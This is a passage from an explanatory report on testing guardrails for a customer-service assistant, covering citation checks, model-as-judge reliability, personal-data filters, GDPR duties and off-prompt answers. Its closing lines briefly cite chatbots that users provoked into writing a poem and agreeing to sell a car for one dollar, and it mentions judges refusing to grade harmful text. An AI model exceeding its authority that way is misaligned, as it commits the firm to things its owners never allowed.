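A classifier then uses the four measurements to predict whether the citation is sound.

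Dassen and colleagues tested detectors of unsupported citations on two small Llama models that wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A third, larger model labelled the citations, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human assessors (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68). About 31% of the smaller Llama model's citations and 19% of the larger one's were unsupported. On the larger Llama model's citations, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.737. It caught 69% of the unsupported citations, but about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were supported (33% precision).

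The method is too weak for a blocking check, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that buy a closed model through an API don't have. The paper's more lasting result may be that the feed-forward layers were more active when the citation was correct, which conflicts with earlier work that blamed hallucination on models relying too much on what they learned in training. The paper also includes a deliberately false citation, to Shakespeare's sonnets, to show how readily people trust citations, and identifies it as false only at the end.

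*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of citations in a commercial product. The researchers put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer from databases of real legal documents. They marked the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone. One tool presented a legal standard for abortion restrictions as current although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The older decision was genuine, so checking the answer against its text alone would not have revealed the error.

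The vendors have changed their products since then, and newer figures are hard to compare with these. Fan and colleagues found a rate of 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, even with web search, but they counted claims rather than whole answers and tested a general model rather than a legal product. Their result suggests that searching real sources still doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show whether the specialised tools have improved.

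### When there is no document to compare with

If the courier's question falls outside the firm's articles, the team can still have the software generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, on the theory that made-up answers vary more. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularised this approach. Its weakness was that differences in wording could count as disagreement even when the answers meant the same thing, as with "half pay" and "50% of the fee".

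Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same. Cherif gives the formula as

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose three of five answers to the courier mean "half pay" and two mean "full pay". The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so H is about 0.67. Dividing by the largest possible value, log 5, gives 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all five answers mean the same, the score is 0.

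Semantic entropy is also 0 if all five answers are wrong in the same way. A model will repeat the same error every time if it has learned a common misconception or keeps receiving the same outdated article. In Cherif's test of four small open models, semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, because the wrong answers converged on common misconceptions. Cherif reversed the score before comparing it with other methods, but a team would need labelled answers to know that it should do the same.

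A simpler measure of agreement between five answers worked in the expected direction, but its AUROC was only 0.638. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and a third of the questions came from a benchmark designed to provoke misconceptions, so the measure may work better with larger models on ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues found that abstaining when two answers disagreed helped much stronger models under scoring that penalised errors.

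Parchiev and colleagues tested a related group of methods, which estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities and internal signals behind a single answer. On answers to questions about short passages, even a combination of the best methods scored only 0.690, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.846 by comparing the same answers with the passages. Biswas and Vernier estimate that repeated sampling also raises costs five to ten times, because the main model has to answer each question repeatedly. For questions that its articles cover, the delivery firm would do better to spend that money on checking answers against the articles.

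## Tests of automated grading by a second model

Checking a reply against the help article can show whether "half pay" is right, but not whether the reply answers the courier's question or sounds rude. A second model acting as a judge can grade a reply on any criterion that someone can put into words. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* says a judge can check factual correctness, citations, formatting and tone, among other things, and that judges and their written criteria need testing too.

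### What a judge receives and returns

A judge consists of a model and a prompt. The prompt supplies the material to grade, the criteria and the form of the verdict. For the courier's reply, it might read:

> Compare the reply with the help article. Fail the reply if it states an amount of pay that the article contradicts or does not give. Otherwise pass it. Ignore tone, length and spelling. First quote the words in the reply and in the article that decide the question. Then write PASS or FAIL.

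The software adds the courier's question, the article and the reply. A good judge would quote "full pay" and "half pay" and return FAIL.

This prompt would not catch the phone number or the tax tip. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* recommends using three to five well-calibrated judges, each checking one aspect of correctness, rather than 20 or 30 noisy ones. The delivery firm would also need a judge that checks whether the reply answers the question, because a reply that never mentions money passes the test above.

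A judge can return a yes-or-no label, a score or a choice between two replies. A blocking check needs a label, or a score with a cut-off, because the software has to either release the reply or stop it. Choosing between two replies is more useful before launch, when a team is comparing versions of its instructions.

Most judge prompts also ask for reasons, which help engineers find out why a reply failed. It seems best to ask for the reasons before the verdict, because reasons written afterward can't affect it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that prompts asking for the verdict first did slightly worse on average, especially with small models.

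Automated grading by a second model became popular through work by Zheng and co-authors in 2023. According to *DesignTaste* (2026), that work compared model judges with human judgments of dialogue and analysed the models' biases towards answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output.

### Agreement that chance can explain

To test a judge model, a team has people grade some of the same replies and compares their grades with the model's. In a hypothetical example, the delivery firm could do this for 100 replies.

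| | Judge: faulty | Judge: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: faulty | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| People: sound | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 92 of the 100 replies, yet the judge caught only one of the five faulty ones. Agreement is high because nearly all the replies are sound and both sides pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

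κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each side called a random 95% of the replies sound, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them by chance. Their actual agreement was 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A judge that passed every reply would have higher raw agreement, at 95%, but a kappa of zero.

Kappa gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight, so a firm that cares more about one of them still needs the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

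### Correcting a reported pass rate

Teams often summarise a judge's verdicts as a pass rate, for example that 90% of replies passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct this figure for the judge's mistakes. The correction needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of sound replies that it passes, and its specificity, which here is the same as the catch rate. The replies that pass are the sound ones that the judge recognised and the faulty ones that it missed:

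observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate a condition's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test.

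Suppose the firm's judge passes 90% of all replies, including 98% of good ones (a sensitivity of 0.98), and rejects 60% of faulty ones (a specificity of 0.60). The true share of good replies is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. Of 1,000 replies, the judge rejects 100, but about 138 are faulty, and the judge passes about 55 of those.

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than about 95% of replies are sound and too low when more are. If 98% were sound, for example, this judge would pass only about 97%, because it would wrongly fail more sound replies than it would wrongly pass faulty ones.

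The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the firm has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled replies. Suppose it used 100 sound and 100 faulty replies, and the judge then graded 1,000 others. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 81% to 94%, which includes the uncorrected 90%. To find 100 faulty replies in a random sample, the firm would have to label about 700, and from those labels alone it could estimate the true rate at 86%, give or take about 3 points. The judge saves work only if the firm can reuse the measured error rates on later batches.

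Reusing a judge's measured error rates is risky when the assistant changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to the same exam questions. He measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's. When he used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores in a subject like this, the comparison could favour the worse model with high confidence.

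The delivery firm could make the same mistake after switching to a new model. Suppose the new model's errors are subtler, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 60%, and the pass rate rises to 93%. If the firm still used the judge's old error rates, it would conclude that the corrected figure had risen from 86% to 91%, when it had risen only to about 87%.

Some judges are too lenient for the correction to work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B passed every research proposal that experts had rated as sound but failed only 5.4% of the weak ones. The formula would divide by 0.054, so a one-point error in the pass rate would move the result by more than 18 points. With a harsher prompt, the same model failed 55.6% of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones.

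### How closely judges match people

Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and five types of prompt and dropped the weaker ones in stages. Their 534 test items covered eight tasks, including spotting personal information, spotting text that could damage a brand, and checking an answer against a reference. The best judge was GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, with an F1 score of 0.96. Several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well. Longer prompts with more guidance helped most of the large models but few of the small ones.

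One person labelled all the items, and roughly half of them were faulty, far more than in most products. If the best judge's precision and catch rate were both 0.96 on these items, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. With the same error rates at the delivery firm, where 3% of replies were faulty, about 43% of the replies it flagged would be faulty.

Biskupski and Kleber also had six of the models review their own verdicts. This lowered the scores of nearly every combination of model and prompt, though GPT-4o's fell by only about 0.01.

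Judge models do best when they are given the correct answer. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 compare models' answers about images with the correct answers. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 examples.

Open-ended questions are much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model matched researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Even the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and 68% of the time afterwards on the preferences they felt strongly about.

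A customer-service assistant falls between these cases. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing an exam. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness and again for correctness, and GPT-5.4 did the same when given the retrieved passages. Four questions have no groundedness score because an input filter had blocked them. The kappas below give partial credit for near misses.

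| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which judge and people gave the same score | 28 of 39 | 18 of 43 |
| Kappa between judge and people | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Average score from people | 1.632 | 1.240 |
| Average score from judge | 1.667 | 1.442 |

On groundedness, the judge and the people disagreed about 11 of the 39 answers, but their average scores were almost identical because the judge scored some answers too high and others too low. A team that looked only at the averages would overestimate the judge's accuracy. Matching averages might be good enough for tracking quality from month to month, but a check that blocks replies has to be right about each one.

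The judge scored correctness too generously overall. The kappa of 0.144 applies to the deployed version of the assistant, which ran a small model at reduced numerical precision to save computing power. When Farinas and colleagues ran the same model at full precision through another provider, the average correctness score from human graders rose to 1.434, and the kappa between them and the judge rose to 0.463. The judge's own scores rose much less, so a university that relied on them would have underestimated how much less accurate the deployed version was. The lower precision may not be the whole cause, since the provider and some of the software also changed, and the test had only 43 questions.

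### Position, length and identical answers

When a judge model compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this effect in four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2, using 419 pairs of answers from a benchmark designed to mislead judges. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, the latest release tested. They also padded answers with harmless filler to measure bias towards length, which was 0.547 for the smallest judge and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

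A judge that grades one reply at a time cannot favour a reply for coming first, but the delivery firm might well compare two versions of its assistant before choosing one. To guard against this bias, it can run each comparison in both orders, at double the cost, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

A judge's bias towards its own answers is harder to establish. In the study of the student assistant, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models. Two judges from other companies also ranked it first, which suggests that its answers were good. But it led the second model by only 0.067 points, and scores varied by about 0.08 between settings that should have made no difference. Farinas and colleagues conclude that their test could neither confirm nor rule out such a bias.

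Newer or larger judge models are not reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain from one MiniMax release to the next on any of their four datasets. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 67.8% with the largest, but on another dataset it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%.

Two capable model judges can also disagree badly. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build working web applications. Its human reviewers agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of the steps they checked, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the other model judges on only 33% to 39%. If the delivery firm changes its judge and the pass rate jumps, the assistant may not have improved. The firm can find out by having both judges grade the same old replies.

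Asking the same judge several times improves accuracy very little. On the misleading pairs, the smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, five such votes are equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent ones.

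A simple way to expose a faulty judge is to show it two identical answers, which it should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 102 items with two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, each given a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither judge ever preferred one of two identical answers with either prompt.

A judge that answered "tie" every time would get the same perfect result, so Usami and colleagues also tested whether the judges could pick the better of two different answers. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 82% of the time. With the strict prompt, this fell to 59%, mainly because it declared 67 ties in 204 comparisons, up from one with the neutral prompt. Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. Two other judges did well with both prompts on the same items, so strictness does not always have this effect.

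In a larger test with 485 items, another judge chose correctly about 80% of the time with the strict prompt. But on items about following precise instructions, it was right in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). A firm relying on the overall figure would have greatly overestimated how well the judge could enforce its product's instructions.

The software around a judge must also handle verdicts it cannot read. One small model in the same study wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that broke the required format. Biskupski and Kleber found judges that returned "somewhat_similar" when the only permitted answers were "similar" and "not_similar", and others that refused to grade harmful text. The delivery firm's software may block many sound replies if it treats unreadable verdicts as failures, and it will let faulty replies through unchecked if it treats them as passes.

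The way software handles unreadable verdicts can also distort research. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But their software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. They accept that some of the gain may have come from the software rather than the debate.

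### When the human labels are wrong

All these tests treat human labels as the correct answer. On one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the best judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.620, compared with 0.562 for people. This result probably reflects noise in the labels more than the judge's ability.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) reports that DoorDash found serious problems in its own labels. Contractors had rated how well restaurants matched searches such as "healthy cheap tacos", on a scale with grades like "partially relevant" and "mostly relevant". A model trained on these ratings had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. DoorDash then had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same pairs of searches and restaurants. Staff from several departments reviewed 35 cases by hand and judged the contractors' rating wrong in 19.

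Raters marked a vegan restaurant that sells burgers and fries as fully relevant to "healthy vegan", but gave a pizza chain that sells oven-roasted wings only half marks for "baked wings". Across 6,824 judgments, disagreement was low for clearly relevant restaurants but exceeded 30% for the "mostly relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant" grades.

The 19 out of 35 can't be taken as an error rate for all the labels, because Miao and Song don't explain how they chose the 35 cases. If they picked ones on which the judge and the raters disagreed, the share would be much higher than in the full set. They also describe one case inconsistently. A café that sold vanilla milk but no vanilla coffee came up for "vanilla coffee". In the text, they say the judge correctly called it irrelevant, but their table gives the reviewers' final score as fully relevant.

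In separate work on tagging food, DoorDash found that the consensus of several strong models was about 20% more accurate than typical human labels.

When faults are rare, even a low rate of human labeling error can make a good judge appear to miss many of them. Suppose 100 of 2,000 replies are faulty and the people who label them get 5% of each kind wrong. They will mark 95 of the faulty replies as faulty, but also 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. A perfect judge would flag only half of those 190 replies, so its measured catch rate would be 50%. If the firm put that figure into the pass-rate formula, the correction would introduce an error.

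To find mistakes in the first person's labels, a second person can review each reply on which the judge and the first person disagreed. In this example, that would find all the mistakes, because the judge is perfect. A real judge makes some of the same mistakes as people, and this review would miss them. The review also can't lower the judge's measured accuracy, because any correction to a label would be in the judge's favour. A fairer review would include a random sample of the replies on which the two agreed.

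DoorDash traced much of the disagreement to the grading scale, which didn't define the difference between "partially" and "mostly" relevant. It replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions that a person or a model could answer from the menu, such as whether the restaurant sells tacos and whether it has items under $12. Miao and Song report that the difference between judges and human raters then dropped significantly, but they give no figure. The same change would suit the delivery firm, which could replace "How helpful is this reply about pay?" with "Does it state the amount in the article?"

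### Criteria that change during grading

Clear questions soon turn out to be incomplete, because people often discover the criteria they need by grading outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this problem criteria drift. For instance, someone at the delivery firm might pass 50 replies that correctly promise half pay, then notice one that doesn't mention that the courier must first mark the job as "restaurant closed". If leaving this out counts as a fault, some of the first 50 replies may need a different label.

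DoorDash had to revise its criteria repeatedly for this reason. Its judge rejected restaurants rated 4.69 for "top rated" searches because the criteria required 4.7. The app rounds ratings, so customers saw 4.7 and the rejection would have made no sense to them. For the search "surprise me with something new", the criteria gave credit for restaurants the customer already ordered from often. Nobody had thought to include novelty in the criteria until such results appeared.

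Some companies plan for these revisions. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for grading search results at LinkedIn in which staff develop the written policy, a collection of decided cases and the judge together. The decided cases show how the policy applies where its wording is unclear. Airbnb advises appointing one person to make the final decision when colleagues disagree about what counts as good behaviour. This makes the labels more consistent, but they also reflect that person's blind spots.

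Each revision of the criteria also makes a team's earlier scores harder to compare with new ones. DoorDash records which version of the criteria produced each score and retests the judge against its human-labelled examples after a change. Miao and Song write that this keeps historical results comparable, but a version number only shows which scores used the same criteria. If the delivery firm starts to fail replies that omit the instruction about marking the job, its pass rate may fall from 90% to 80% with no change in the assistant. To compare the two periods, the firm would have to regrade a sample of the old replies under the new criteria and relabel the examples it uses to measure the judge's errors.

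## Tests of filters for personal data

Although a judge model can check an AI's reply for a customer's phone number, a specialised detector is faster and cheaper. The best detectors find most phone numbers, but whether a number has been leaked depends on where it came from and who is reading it.

### How personal data gets into a reply

Personal data in a reply can come from the model's training data, from records that the product's software adds to the question, or from the user's own messages.

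The customer's number came from the order record. For many product teams, such records are the most important source of leaks, because they are up to date, they concern the firm's own customers, and the model is supposed to use them. They are also the source the firm controls best, since it decides what its own software retrieves but can't change what its supplier trained the model on.

The firm can therefore prevent this leak before the model writes anything. The software can check the courier's login and the status of the job, and give the model the customer's number only while the courier still has the meal to deliver. The check should rely on the login because a courier could tell the model that he is the customer. An output filter that catches 95% of phone numbers would let one in twenty through.

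On Software Engineering Radio, Veera, the AT&T architect, recommended other defences besides purpose-built copies of the data. Ordinary software would check each database query the model requests and could refuse any that would retrieve more than the task needs. The last layer filters the model's inputs and outputs. Veera warned that ready-made filters for this layer mostly screen for generally harmful content, not for the company's own data.

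Personal data that users supply is less of a problem at first. If a user types in his bank details and the assistant repeats them to him, nobody learns anything new. The risk comes later, if the firm stores the conversation where another user's search can retrieve it, or trains a model on it.

### What models remember from training

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Carlini and co-authors showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised text that included people's contact details. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeat such details more often when they are larger or trained for longer. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), models are more likely to memorise both text that appears several times in the training data and sequences that are rare or unique.

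Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Gemma 3 models memorised long passages at a much lower rate than their predecessors. A detector flagged no personal information in the memorised passages. Because the detector uses broad rules that tend to flag too much, this result is fairly reassuring, though it covers only one family of models and one way of prompting them.

Some apparent leaks may be guesses rather than memorised data. If a prompt contains someone's name and employer, a model may guess the email address from the company's usual format. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a test that controls for such cues. The person whose address appears may not care whether the model memorised or guessed it, but deleting the address from the training data would not prevent a guess.

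*TRAP* (2026) cites evidence that models leak personal information at higher rates after a company trains them further on its own data, and lists support tickets and patient records among the data at risk. It also cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall but identified certain patients as part of the training data almost perfectly. A low average leak rate may therefore hide a high risk for a few people. If the delivery firm trained its assistant on old support tickets, it would have to remove customers' numbers first, because a login check can't withhold what the model has memorised.

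### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors search for patterns, such as an @ sign in the middle of a string or a run of 16 digits. A checksum, which is a calculation on the digits themselves, can then rule out many strings that only look like identifiers. Payment cards use the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a two-digit number, subtract 9.
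3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

In the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, while eight 1s stay the same. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

The last digit of a payment card number is chosen so that a weighted sum of all the digits is a multiple of 10. Only one of the ten possible last digits meets this test, so one random 16-digit string in ten passes. If a delivery firm used random 16-digit order numbers, a detector that relied on the format and the checksum would mistake about a tenth of them for card numbers. It would also miss a card number with one mistyped digit, even though the other 15 digits would still be exposed. Phone numbers have no checksum, so a pattern can check only their length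 and prefix.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns with a model that recognises names. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that its teams have used Presidio alongside language models but warns that it "isn't foolproof". Presidio gives each item it finds a confidence score. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), a pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum. These scores are fixed weights rather than probabilities, so an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.85 can't expect 85% of the flagged items to be personal data.

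### Detectors that use context

Names and addresses follow no fixed pattern, and a word like "May" can be a customer's name or a month. Name-recognition models learn to identify words that refer to people and places by training on labelled sentences. GLiNER models also let a team list the categories it wants to find.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, starts from a small language model. OpenAI retrained it to label each token as one of eight kinds of private data or as none of them, using the words on both sides. It is meant to flag a private person's phone number but not a company's. In its model card for the filter, OpenAI (2026) reports how much the catch rate depends on a clue such as "my home number is":

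| Type of data | No clue | Clue after the data | Clue before the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Person's name | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Phone number | 32% | 57% | 92% |
| Address | 21% | 37% | 41% |

The assistant's reply to the courier would probably introduce the number with words like "call the customer on", which is the easiest case for the filter. If the courier asked for the number and the assistant replied with only the digits, the filter would probably miss them unless the firm's software also gave the filter the question. The filter also missed many items in unusual formats, catching 67% of those with their digits written as words and 63% of those with odd spacing.

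### Redaction, placeholders and blocking

Once a detector finds the customer's number, the firm can redact it, replace it with a placeholder or block the whole reply. Redaction would leave "call the customer on [phone number]", which protects the customer while the courier still learns about his pay. Blocking would protect the customer equally well, but the courier would lose the rest of the answer, so blocking makes more sense when private details appear throughout the reply.

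A reversible placeholder works differently because the software inserts it before the model sees the record, so the model never handles the real data. In Microsoft's example, a US social security number becomes "TOKEN-ABCD-EFGH", and anyone with the linking key can restore it. At the delivery firm, the model would write "call the customer on TOKEN-1", and the software would put the real phone number back only if the courier still had to deliver the meal.

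Replacing the phone number with a placeholder works only if the detector finds the number in the record, which is easy when the record has a phone field and harder when a customer has typed the number into a delivery note. The model must also copy the placeholder exactly. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that substitutes invented values for the real ones and then restores the originals. If the tool failed to restore a number, the courier would get a believable but wrong one, so an obvious placeholder is safer.

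### Catch rates by type of data

Many tests report only an overall score, with no false alarm rate for ordinary traffic. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set each detector so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. They then measured catch rates on synthetic messages in eight languages. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

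| Type of data | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA's GLiNER | GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Payment card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | not compared |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | not compared |

Hsu and Berlin work for Cisco and built the detector in the first column. It was also the fastest, with a typical delay of 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter. On a second set of messages, their detector caught 99.5% of phone numbers and Privacy Filter caught 86.6%, so the ranking for phone numbers depends on the test.

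The results also depend on who labelled the messages. In the first dataset, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labelled as containing a passport number, although nothing in it suggests a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data with a language model that required evidence from the context. The same output from their detector caught 92.3% of social security numbers by the new labels but 23.7% by the old ones. Two judge models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of the disputed cases sampled from this dataset, so neither set of labels is clearly right.

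Names and addresses are harder to find than numbers. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on English customer-support messages. Its F1 score was 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers, but 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. Across all types, it caught 84% of the items, but 54% of what it flagged was wrong. Uppala required exact boundaries, so the filter got no credit for masking a surname if it missed the first name. OpenAI scored individual tokens on a different dataset and reported that the filter caught 98% of those containing personal data, and that 94% of the tokens it flagged were correct.

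Presidio's results vary even more. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), it detected email addresses perfectly and phone numbers almost perfectly. But in *PIIBench* (2026), it found none of 23 payment card numbers. If the dataset's creators made up the digits at random, about nine in ten of the numbers would fail the Luhn check, which may partly explain the result. *SurrogateShield* reports that Presidio flags every date as a date of birth, so only 51% of those flags were correct. The delivery firm would have to switch that rule off to keep the filter from removing paydays from replies about pay.

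Some of the most sensitive data has no pattern. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion, health, criminal offences and dates of birth. GPT-4.1 caught 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77%. Presidio caught 2% of partial details, such as the last four digits of a number, while the two large models caught 78% and 84%. Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state someone's religion more plainly than real people do, which would make the task easier for the large models.

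### Catch rates by language

Hsu and Berlin's detector caught 100% of the card, tax and social security numbers in English and 99% in German, but only 65% in Hindi and in Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER caught 66% in English, 62% in German, 41% in Hindi and 51% in Telugu. These figures cover only the numbers that both sets of labels included. Some misses were numbers that a detector found but put in the wrong category. For example, GLiNER2 labelled a card number in one German message as a phone number. Such an error matters if a firm blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers.

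OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter caught between 80% (Hausa) and 93% (Portuguese) of the personal data in synthetic text in 13 languages. Uppala found far lower scores on names in encyclopedic text, where the filter's F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom the filter is supposed to ignore, so the English score may understate its ability. But the presence of public figures can't explain why the filter did so much worse in Farsi and Ukrainian than in English.

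Presidio outperformed Privacy Filter in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026), which tested detectors on human-labelled text in seven languages. Presidio scored 61.4 out of 100, GLiNER2 69.1 and Graehl's own detector 88.2, while the best of five versions of Privacy Filter scored 37.0. OpenAI's original version is designed to ignore organisations and general locations, which Graehl's test counts, and this may explain part of the gap.

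A team can often improve a detector with a few examples of its own. Uppala found that a general-purpose model trained on 100 labelled German support messages scored 0.83, compared with 0.60 for Privacy Filter without further training. Graehl points out that the comparison was looser than usual, and Uppala did accept partial matches from the trained model but not from Privacy Filter. OpenAI also reports that training its own filter on a tenth of the available examples raised the filter's F1 score on medical and legal questions from 0.545 to 0.962.

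### What a detector cannot decide

A detector that catches most phone numbers may still be poor at telling leaks from proper uses. Suppose 20 of the delivery firm's 10,000 replies give a customer's phone number to the wrong person. Another 500 properly include a phone number, such as the firm's support line or the number of a customer waiting for a meal. A detector that catches 95% of phone numbers and wrongly flags 0.1% of replies without one would flag 19 leaks, 475 proper replies and about 9 replies with no number, so only about 4% of the flagged replies would be leaks.

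Most of those alarms are easy to remove with information the detector doesn't have. The software can ignore the firm's public numbers, then look up any other number in the order records to check whether this courier still has a delivery for that customer. Privacy Filter tries to separate private numbers from business ones, which helps with the support line, but it can't determine whether a delivery is finished.

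The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this kind of problem in 2004 as one of "contextual integrity". She argued that sharing information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people gave it. If a customer gives a courier her phone number so that he can find her door, he breaks those norms by calling her the next day. Group chats make it harder to judge what is proper to share, because one reply reaches several people with different rights to know. *MuPPET* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants in such conversations.

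Detectors also miss people who can be identified without being named. Suppose the assistant tells a courier that the complaint came from the nurse on Mill Lane who orders after midnight. The sentence contains no name, number or full address, but her neighbours would know who she is. Vats and colleagues put details like city and job title in their lowest tier of sensitivity because such details identify someone only in combination. A filter that flagged every job title and street would block many harmless replies, so the firm would do better to keep complainants' details out of the courier's assistant.

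### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data without delay. noyb's complaint about the false murder story relies on this rule. A filter for personal data does little to help an organisation comply with it, because the filter detects private details without checking whether they are true.

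The GDPR also requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and suitable protection against unauthorised disclosure. It sets stricter conditions for data about health, religion and some other subjects, and Presidio did worst on these kinds of data. The law still applies when a firm replaces a customer's number with a reversible token, because the firm can restore the number.

If the assistant gives a customer's number to someone not entitled to it, the firm may have to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it might be for a customer hiding from a violent former partner, the firm must normally tell the customer too. To do that, it needs a record of which courier saw the number.

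## Tests of checks for off-prompt answers

An off-prompt answer is one the firm doesn't want its assistant to give, even if it states the correct pay and reveals nobody's phone number. These answers fall into five kinds. Software can check for some kinds exactly, while others need a model or a person to judge them.

| Kind | Example from the courier's assistant | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | A paragraph where the app expects a number | Exactly, with a program |
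| Wrong language | An English reply to a courier who wrote in Polish | Almost exactly, with a language classifier |
| Outside the topic | The tax tip | By judgement |
| Against an explicit instruction | Five sentences where the limit is three, or a sarcastic tone | Exactly for the limit, by judgement for the tone |
| Beyond the product's authority | A promise of full pay | By judgement, unless other software sets the amount |

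DPD's chatbot went off topic when it wrote a poem, and the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot exceeded its authority when it agreed to sell a car for one dollar. Those users were provoking the chatbots, and deliberate attacks need separate defences, but honest users get off-prompt answers too.

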